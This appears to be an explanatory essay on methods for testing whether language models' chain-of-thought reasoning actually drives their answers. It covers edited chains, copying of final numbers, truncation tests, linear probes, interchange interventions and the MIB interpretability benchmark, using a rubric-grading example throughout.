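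A replacement in the last layers probably comes too late to affect the next number. Kang and colleagues suggest that replacement fails in the first few layers because the model checks the number against the rest of the chain there and relies on it less if it doesn't fit. Activations replaced after that check would carry no sign of a mismatch, because they come from a run in which the number was right.

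However, the whole chain in the other run fits the new sum, so by the middle layers the activations could already contain information besides the number that helps produce that sum. That would raise the success rate even if the model detected nothing.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Attention is the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and the attention pattern determines how much weight each earlier token gets. The researchers recorded these patterns on 20 other additions, with and without an edit. They then edited the text of the 256 chains as before, but forced the model to use the recorded patterns.

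| Attention pattern | How often the model followed the edit |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| Recorded on chains without an edit | 73.3% |
| Recorded on chains with an edit | 14.7% |

The last row is a control, because forcing a pattern from a different addition might change the answers simply by disrupting the model's computation. Patterns from edited chains did not make the model follow the edit more often. So the model apparently gives the number much more weight in ordinary runs than in edited ones, and a plain text edit underestimates how much the model relies on this step.

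This was one of the clearest cases. Patterns from unedited chains generally raised the following rate at the other steps too, but most of those effects were smaller. Both kinds of recorded pattern lowered the following rate at the copying step after "So the sum is". Kang and colleagues think that forcing a pattern does some damage, and that this damage affects the original sum less because the model can get that sum from several places.

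Kang and colleagues also tried to find out how the model marks an edited number. They tested a direction in activations that they interpret as something like doubt, which other researchers had found makes models backtrack more. Subtracting it at layer 12 raised the following rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited activations had almost no overlap with this direction, so they call the result inconclusive.

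These results all come from one easy task, and they depend on the model. A smaller DeepSeek model, with a different prompt and chain format, followed edits to its additions much more often. Nobody has repeated the attention experiment with rubrics, so we don't know how much of the gap between self-consistency and strong faithfulness comes from the same cause. However, a false mark in a rubric contradicts the student's answer, much as the edited 611 contradicts the 511 before it.

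### When the model just copies the last number

An answer can also change to match an edit without the model doing any reasoning. Suppose a grader's chain ends with "Total: 5" and someone changes the 5 to a 6. If the grader then answers 6, it may only have copied the total.

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) measured how much copying contributes in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Liu took grade school math problems that each model could solve, put a worked solution into the model's response, and had the model add only the final answer. The solutions came in three versions.

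| Numbers in the solution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, correct final number | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All wrong, including the final number | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |

Gemma's scores are low throughout because it handled this prompt format poorly. For all three models, accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the final number is correct, which makes a difference of 54 to 92 percentage points. Correcting the intermediate numbers as well adds at most 2.4 points.

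Qwen already scored 100% with wrong intermediate numbers, so correct ones could not raise its score. Liu therefore repeated the comparison with a version of Qwen that scored only 73.5%. Correct intermediate numbers added 2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 6).

The models may still be able to use the steps. In further versions, Liu kept the intermediate numbers correct and changed only the end of the solution.

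| End of the solution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Cut off before the final number | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Cut off, plus a closing sentence without a number | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| No solution at all | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

When the final number in the reasoning was wrong, Qwen copied it 92% of the time. When Liu removed that number, Qwen got 40% of the answers right from the same steps. So Qwen could sometimes use the steps, but mostly didn't when there was a number to copy. Much of its success without the number came from finishing the last calculation. Its accuracy was 45% when a single operation on numbers in the last remaining sentence gave the answer, and 23% otherwise.

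The wording around the number also matters. When Liu added a wrong number after a correct solution, Qwen copied it 89% of the time when it followed "the answer is", 45% when it stood alone, and 21% when it followed "Note". Two researchers who insert the same wrong number with different wording could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much the model relies on its chain of thought.

Liu also let the models write their own solutions. Their answers matched the last number in the chain 96 to 97% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. This is weak evidence of copying, although Liu takes it as confirmation. A model that works through the problem, makes a mistake and states the result will also give an answer that matches its last number.

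Copying the last number can still be faithful. If the steps produced that number, the chain accurately describes where the answer came from. The experiments show only that an answer can follow the last line of a text without depending on the lines above it, and Liu makes no claim about how models produce their chains.

Somewhat larger models copy wrong numbers less often. Qwen2.5-7B chose an added wrong number 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 4.5 to 32% of the time, depending on the kind of number. Correct intermediate numbers raised the Llama model's score by about 20 points. Both models still depended heavily on having the correct final number present, and Liu calls these results preliminary because they cover only two models.

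In *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) put the words of a chain of thought in random order, and models still answered much more accurately than with no chain. Presumably the right words steer the model towards the right topic or answer. A gain in accuracy from written reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model followed the argument.

### Truncated chains and added mistakes

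Both problems affect two tests from 2023 that later studies still build on. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, researchers mostly at Anthropic ran them on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In the truncation test, researchers cut the chain of reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives its final answer after the first of four sentences, the other three may be justifying an answer it had already reached.

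In the added-mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the tested model continued from there. One question says that 30% of people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The tested model originally calculated 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. After the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

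Each test's score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain. These are three of the eight tasks.

| Task | Truncation | Added mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

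The researchers concluded that the model relies on its chain much more for some tasks than for others. On the logic questions, the chain often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

The truncation results are harder to interpret because the model almost always stated its answer near the end of the chain. If its final answer changes only when the last sentences appear, the model may just be copying the answer stated there. In a separate test of whether rewording the chain matters, the researchers reworded only part of it, because rewording all of it would have included the stated answer and trivially produced the same result.

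The added-mistake test has the opposite problem. It treats an unchanged answer as evidence that the reasoning was an after-the-fact justification, even if the model openly corrected the mistake, as GPT-OSS-20B usually did. Kang and colleagues add that even if the reasoning after an edit were clearly an after-the-fact justification, that wouldn't show that the original reasoning was one too.

To compare models of different sizes, the 2023 researchers used a less compute-intensive measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They took a high rate as a sign of unfaithfulness, and based their finding that larger models mostly rely less on their reasoning on this measure.

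High accuracy alone produces a high rate of agreement. On the easy science questions, the model was right 96% of the time both ways, so the two answers had to agree on at least 96 + 96 − 100 = 92% of questions, whatever role the chain played.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested the measure on three families of open models. At first it had almost no relationship with accuracy (R² = 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). Many of the weak models preferred one answer letter regardless of the question, so they too gave the same answer twice. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the measure by the rate at which a model picks the same letter after someone shuffles the options:

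normalised rate = (same answer with and without a chain) / (same letter after shuffling, without a chain)

After this correction, R² rose to 0.74, so the unfaithfulness measure largely reflected how good the model was at the task.

Three hypothetical models answering four-option questions show why. One that always picks A scores 100% / 100% = 1. One that guesses at random scores 25% / 25% = 1. One that is always right scores 100% / 25% = 4, because the correct option has the same letter a quarter of the time. The corrected measure therefore partly tracks accuracy by construction, and the 0.74 would probably be lower with a different correction.

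Their broader objection doesn't depend on that number. A model that can answer without a chain of thought may still use one when it has it.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies truncation to newer models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and finds that accuracy rises as they see more of the reasoning chain. Truncation adds no false statement to the text, so the model has no contradiction to react to. But evaluators need to know whether the part they kept already states the answer.

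### Controls for an edited rubric

Suppose a grader writes the marks (true, false, true, false) for our student, followed by "Total: 5". Changing the last mark to true raises the implied score to 6. The test can show different things depending on what the evaluator does with the stated total.

| Edited text | Adds up the marks | Copies the total | Scores the student's answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
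| Last mark changed, total removed | 6 | No total to copy | 5 |
| Last mark changed, total still 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Marks unchanged, total changed to 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Last mark and total both changed | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The version with both changes can't show whether the model adds the marks or copies the total, even though it looks the most natural. Removing the total shows whether the model uses the marks, and changing only the total shows whether it copies the total. If the model repeats a mark elsewhere in its reasoning, the evaluator should run the test with one copy changed and again with all of them changed. In the addition study, changing every copy instead of one raised the rate at which the model followed the change from 21% to 100%.

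The edits should also be ones that the model might have written itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares two ways of changing a model's reasoning in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had almost no effect on what the model did. When the model itself generated sentences with the intended meaning at that point in its reasoning, they had larger effects in the expected direction.

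For a rubric, the evaluator could have the model mark each exam 20 times and look for items whose marks vary. If the model marks the fourth item true in 6 runs and false in 14, either value is plausible, and swapping one for the other shouldn't look like tampering. But this method selects borderline exams, where the student's answer provides little evidence against an edited mark. The model may follow edits more often on these exams than on clear ones, so the evaluator should report the two groups separately.

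Some scores change after any disturbance, so the test also needs a neutral edit, such as replacing "true" with "yes" throughout. Suppose 60 of 100 scores move to the predicted value after an edit that changes the meaning, and 4 do so after a neutral one. Then about 56 of the 60 are due to the edit's content. A harmless mistake, such as a wrong exam date, is a useful second control. If the model follows an edited mark less often when the date is also wrong, visible errors probably make it rely less on the text in general.

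The evaluator should also run each edit twice, once requiring an immediate score and once letting the grader keep writing first. Suppose the grader follows the edited mark on 80 of 100 exams when it must score immediately, but on only 20 when it can keep writing. If it changes the mark back in writing on the other 60 of those 80, it uses the marks but also checks them when it can keep writing. If it leaves the edited mark in place and still gives the old score, the written rubric no longer explains the grade.

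## Looking inside the model for a label it was not given

An evaluator needs access to a grader's activations to tell whether it works out the marks internally or scores by vocabulary. Outside researchers normally have that access only for open-weight models.

1. Remove the marks from every place where they could enter, and make the model give its score immediately so that it can't write any marks itself.
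2. Record the model's activations as it reads each exam, and train a probe to predict one of the marks from them. The annotators' marks go to the probe and never to the model.
3. Test the probe on new exams, and compare its accuracy with what it achieves on a control task and on an untrained copy of the model.
4. Replace the activations that seem to hold the mark with those from an exam where the mark is different. If the model uses the mark, the score should change to whatever the answer rule gives for the new set of marks.

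A successful probe shows that the mark can be read from the activations, but only the replacement in step 4 tests whether the model uses it.

### What a probe can work out by itself

As a made-up example, suppose a probe for the third mark is right on 85% of new exams. If 60% of students earned the mark, a probe that always predicts "true" would already be right on 60% of the exams.

A control task measures how much the probe can learn regardless of what the model has computed. The evaluator keeps the activations but replaces the marks with arbitrary labels, for instance by tossing a coin for each chemical term and labelling every exam by the first term it mentions. Computing such a label would not help the model. If the probe still predicts it 80% of the time, 85% accuracy on the real mark is only weak evidence that the model computed the mark.

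An untrained copy of the model has the same layers and connections but random parameters. It has learned no chemistry, but its activations still depend on the words in the exam. If a probe also gets 80% of the marks right from those activations, it is probably predicting the marks from the vocabulary.

Rubric marks need a further check because strong students tend to earn most of them, so a probe trained on the third mark may only have learned to detect good answers. The evaluator can test whether the probe distinguishes exams that have the same score but differ on the third mark. For example, the marks (true, false, true, false) and (true, true, false, false) both give a score of 5.

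Even a probe that passes these checks may be doing some of the reasoning. Most probes are linear, which means that they give each possible answer a score by multiplying the activations by fixed weights and adding up the results, along with a constant. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, a and b, that the model has not added. The probe can give each candidate sum s the score

2s(a + b) − s²

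For a = 2 and b = 3, this is 24 for s = 4, 25 for s = 5 and 24 for s = 6. The correct sum always gets the highest score, so the probe has done the addition. A control task with random answers wouldn't reveal this. The probe can't learn an arbitrary table from a and b in the same way, so its accuracy on the control task would be low, which would wrongly suggest that it wasn't doing the addition itself.

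A model may also not use a value that a probe can read. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?", where the answer depends on B but not C. Before Qwen2.5-32B wrote anything, probes read B correctly on up to 62.8% of these problems and C on up to 64.4%.

Models sometimes fail to use values they need. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probes had often found the right one earlier in the text. In one problem, B was 4, but the model wrote 0.

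### Swapping a partial sum

An interchange intervention on activations is easiest to follow in a tiny network. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes a hypothetical one that adds three numbers correctly and has three nodes, L1, L2 and L3, between its input and output. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, S₁, stores it at L3, and then adds the third number.

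1. For the input [1, 3, 5], the hypothesis gives S₁ = 4 and an output of 9.
2. For [4, 5, 6], it gives S₁ = 9 and an output of 15.
3. If S₁ from the second input replaces S₁ in the first, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14.
4. To test this, the researcher runs the network on [4, 5, 6] and records the activation at L3. The researcher then runs it on [1, 3, 5], replaces the activation at L3 with the recorded one, and checks whether the output is 14.

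The two inputs are well chosen because different contents at L3 would lead to different outputs.

| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |
| The second number | 11 |
| The first number | 12 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |

An output of 14 is one piece of evidence, so the researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs where the network's output matches the prediction. The Stanford AI Lab post notes that a network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have imperfect interchange intervention accuracy, because it computes the answers some other way.

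The same design works for the grader. Our student's marks, (true, false, true, false), give a score of 5, and another student's marks, (false, false, false, true), give a score of 1. If the evaluator transfers only the third mark from the other exam, our student's score should become 3. A score of 1 would suggest the swap carried over the other exam's whole score, and a score of 5 would mean it had no effect. If the other exam had scored 3, the evaluator could not have told whether the swap transferred the third mark or the whole score.

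### Sub-answers that appear as the model writes

Kudo and colleagues tested whether models work out the answer before beginning their chain of thought. They used nine open-weight models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Yi, Llama and Mistral families. The problems had five levels of difficulty and required one to three calculations with single digits. Three worked examples showed the models how to write out the steps.

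The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and position in the text, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No calculation appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 makes 5. They treated a value as computed once a probe read it correctly more than 90% of the time.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?"

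| Value | Calculations needed | Best probe accuracy before the chain | Where accuracy first passed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | In the equation "C = 3" |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | In the equation "B = 5" |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | In the equation "A = 6" |

Probe accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared in the text. That timing matters because detecting 5 after the model has written "B = 5" gives no evidence of where the 5 came from. All nine models showed a similar pattern on problems with two calculations.

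There is strong evidence that the models hadn't computed the final answer, A, in advance. On the two-calculation problems, the probes' best accuracy before the chain was 17.8% for five of the nine models. The accuracies for such different models would be unlikely to match to a decimal place unless the probes had found nothing and were always predicting the most common digit.

The evidence for B, the value that takes one calculation, is less clear. Probe accuracy before the chain ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%, so the activations contained some information about B. The models may have partly computed B, or the probes may have combined the two digits themselves. The problems mix addition and subtraction, so a probe that always added would be right about half the time, close to the 50.5% measured for Qwen2.5-7B. This is only a guess, but probes combining the digits would also explain why they could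 read the irrelevant C about as well as B.

A model that computes values during the chain may not need the chain. Kudo and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B give only the final answer to the two-calculation problems. It was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 99.5% when it wrote just the intermediate result and the answer. When the model wrote no steps, a probe for B reached 69.1% before the model began to answer and 79.2% afterward.

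This B is a candidate for an internal label because it doesn't appear in the output. The paper stresses that no probe passed 90% in this setting and suggests that the model doesn't represent values for problems it can't solve. But reaching 90% would be difficult for a probe trained to find correct values when the model gets 22% of the answers wrong. Measuring probe accuracy separately for the problems the model solved and the ones it missed would be a better test.

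### Do the written steps affect the answer?

After the probes, Kudo and colleagues intervened on activations. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B solves "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3", where the answer is 6. They replaced activations with those from "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4", where the answer is 7. Each swap covered one equation and four layers and left the existing text unchanged. They counted a swap as successful if the model's next digit became the one from the other problem.

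Swaps in the chain often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while swaps in the problem statement had little effect. The value of B depended on the copy of "B = 1 + 3" in the chain and hardly at all on the original in the problem. (In the other model families, the problem statement had a weak effect.)

The measure for the final answer differs slightly from the test described above. If a swap transferred only B = 6, the answer should be 2 + 6 = 8, which the researchers would count as a failure. Their success rate therefore shows where the model carries the whole answer and can miss places where it carries only B. They also report how often the original answer stayed the same, which helps because an answer of 8 would count as neither a success nor unchanged.

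The step where the model writes "A = 2 + 4" is easier to interpret, because the 4 is the value of B. Swaps in the preceding equation, "B = 4", changed that digit, but swaps in the calculation "B = 1 + 3" had little effect. The model apparently reused the result it had written instead of calculating it again, so in these problems the written label does control the next step. Kudo and colleagues limit their conclusion about faithfulness to such controlled settings, with simple arithmetic and a fixed reasoning format.

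### Correct answers from a failed chain

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) seem to report the opposite in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, that a model's activations can contain the solution even when its written reasoning is wrong. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade school math problems.

Each model attempted every problem twice, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to give only the final number. Llama's accuracy was 84.6% with a chain of thought and 8.7% without. The researchers then took the activations of a single token in the chain, at one layer, put them at the end of the answer-only prompt, and let the model continue freely. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such swap led Llama to the correct answer. These included all but six of the problems it had got wrong with a chain of thought.

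"At least one" is a lenient standard because the researchers tried every token in the chain at about half the layers. A chain of 100 tokens in a 32-layer model allows about 1,600 attempts. If each had an independent 0.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. But luck alone doesn't explain the result, because the actual success rates were much higher than 0.3%, averaging 12.6% of attempts even for chains that had led to a wrong answer.

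What the model wrote after the swap is more informative.

| Llama's output after the swap | Share with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Only a final answer | 10.8% |

When the model gave only an answer, it did little better than the 8.7% it achieved without a swap. Most of the gain came when the swap made it write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. In one example, the original chain had calculated 145% of 200 as 0.145 × 200. After the swap, the model calculated 45% of 200 correctly and reached the right total. It solved the problem again, so the activations need not have contained the solution.

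The best single location was also near the start of the chain. When Llama had enough room to write, swaps from that location led to correct answers on 71 to 80% of problems, close to its ordinary accuracy with a chain. An early token may mostly carry a signal to start working through the problem.

Mehrafarin and colleagues checked whether any disturbance would have the same effect. When they replaced the activations behind successful swaps with random numbers of the same overall size, only 20.7% of the swaps still worked. But this doesn't rule out that activations from a real chain about a different problem might also set off step-by-step reasoning. Because both runs concerned the same problem, a correct answer couldn't show whether the swap transferred the answer or only got the model to write out steps. As evidence that content matters, they report that swaps from number tokens worked less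 often than swaps from verbs, even when both led to full reasoning.

The two studies' results are compatible. Kudo and colleagues looked for answers before the chain began, while Mehrafarin and colleagues took all their activations from inside it. The results would conflict if early tokens in the chain already held the final answer, but swaps from those tokens worked best when the model had room to write. When it had fewer than 25 tokens, swaps from the last quarter of the chain solved the most problems, although finding them took a search over at least 50 locations. This pattern is consistent with the model working out its answer as it writes.

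The second study adds that a wrong chain doesn't prove the model was unable to solve the problem, since it may just have made a mistake while writing that chain.

### Two facts and an unwritten link

Factual questions can have a hidden intermediate label too. Answering "Who is the mother of the singer of *Thriller*?" requires two facts, that Michael Jackson sang *Thriller* and that his mother is Katherine Jackson. Michael Jackson is Z, which researchers usually call the bridge entity. If the model answers immediately, it has to identify him without writing his name.

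Early studies found that models often fail to combine two facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with describing the "compositionality gap" in 2023, where a model answers each question correctly on its own but gets the combined question wrong. According to Kudo and colleagues, a 2024 study by Sohee Yang and colleagues found signs that models work out the bridge entity first. But another 2024 study, by Biran and colleagues, found that later layers often fail to use it. A probe would have found the bridge entity in those failures, although the model did not use it. Biran and colleagues' remedy copies activations from a later layer to an earlier one, so that the model has layers left in which to look up the second fact. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) calls this "backpatching".

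The gap persisted in newer work. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed up to 18% of two-step questions even though they had answered both parts correctly.

Recalling the facts is only part of the difficulty. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt, which had seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three stated that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last was a question about someone's birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers trained all the models from scratch, and only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better than guessing, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

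Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, studied recall with invented facts. An ordinary transformer answered almost none of their two-step questions. They built models that run the same layers twice and pass the bridge entity from the first run to the second as if it were a word in the input. Two of three versions answered almost perfectly after training that rewarded only the answer. With ordinary training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell because the second step got worse, although the model could still recall both facts.

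These research models are much smaller than the largest commercial ones, so their failures don't show what the best current models can do without writing out intermediate steps.

### Has the model simply memorised the answer?

A correct answer to the *Thriller* question is weak evidence that the model worked in two steps. Many web pages mention both the album and Katherine Jackson, so the model could have learned a direct link between them and skipped the step of identifying the singer. Several checks make this explanation less likely.

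- Ask for both facts separately, and keep only the questions where the model knows both. If it knows the final answer but not the bridge entity, it probably used a direct link.
- Remove the part of the question that identifies the bridge entity. If the model still answers "Katherine Jackson" when asked for the mother of a famous singer, the full question isn't testing whether it can combine facts.
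- Choose facts that are unlikely to appear together in the training data. Nobody can be certain of this for a commercial model, so the strictest tests use invented facts and a model trained from scratch.

Zhang and Chen used test questions whose bridge entity appears in no two-step question during training. Leaving out only the test questions themselves would be a weaker test, because the model might have seen other two-step questions with the same bridge entity and learned facts about it in a form that works only as a second step.

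An interchange intervention can also test for a direct link. Suppose we run the model on "Where was the singer of *Purple Rain* born?" and transfer the activations that seem to represent the singer, Prince, to the *Thriller* question. If the model uses the bridge entity, it should output the name of Prince's mother. "Minneapolis" would mean that the swap carried over the answer to the *Purple Rain* question, and "Katherine Jackson" would mean that the swap had no effect, as we would expect from a direct link. If both questions asked for a mother, we couldn't tell whether the swap had transferred the singer or the answer.

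### How well do current methods find such variables?

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding out how a model produces its answers. In one part, researchers propose an intermediate variable, and each method has to find activations that play that variable's role. The benchmark scores the methods with interchange interventions, using only items the model answers correctly.

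In the multiple-choice tasks, the proposed variable is the position of the correct option, which the model would then use to look up the letter. Suppose the options in one question are A to D and the fourth is correct, while in another they are P to S and the second is correct. Transferring the position from the second question to the first should change the first answer from D to B, while transferring the letter should change it to Q. The benchmark reports strong evidence for this variable. The best method, distributed alignment search, learns which combination of activations to swap, and it separated the position from the letter in many layers. Swapping all the activations at one location worked in some layers but poorly on average, because the position and the letter share activations.

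Addition was much harder. To add 17 and 25 on paper, we carry a 1 from the units to the tens, while adding 30 and 47 needs no carry. If a model has a variable for the carry, copying its value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The methods did no better than chance in Gemma-2 and detected only faint signs of the variable in Llama-3.1.

The models might not use a carry at all. They could estimate the size of the sum and work out its last digit separately. The benchmark's researchers proposed the carry variable themselves, and nobody knows what procedure these models use, so a failure to find the variable may mean that the hypothesis is wrong.

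The methods might also have missed a carry that is there. In most tasks, the benchmark searches every layer but only a few token positions that the researchers picked by hand. A model can also spread a variable over several places. If the three-number network stored half of S₁ at L2 and half at L3, swapping L3 alone would change the output from 9 to 11.5, and a researcher looking for 14 would record a failure. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the number of possible locations and combinations is astronomically large, so researchers often use probes to decide where to look.

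Methods can fail to find something that is certainly in the model. *MIB* trained a model to contain a known circuit, a set of connections that carries out a particular task, and had each method rank the model's connections by importance. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, but one that measures the exact effect of each connection scored only 0.28. *MIB* suggests that this method may have done badly elsewhere in the benchmark because it is slow and was run on fewer examples. The test concerns connections rather than variables, but it shows that one failed search is weak evidence that a model lacks what was searched for.

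*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition based on the same benchmark, in which one team made significant gains in finding variables, partly by using non-linear methods. Such methods can find variables that the model stores in more complicated ways. But they have the same problem as powerful probes, because a flexible enough method may construct the variable rather than find it in the model. Testing on new pairs of inputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

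A failed search for the third rubric mark therefore means only that a particular method didn't find it in the places searched. The evaluator can make the result more informative by running the same search on a version of the task where the mark is certainly present, such as one with the marks in the prompt. Suppose swaps based on that search produce the predicted score on 90% of exams when the marks are in the prompt, but no more often than chance when they aren't. The method and the number of exams were then enough to find a mark that the model uses, which makes it more likely that the model doesn't compute one itself. If the search fails in both cases, it provides no evidence.
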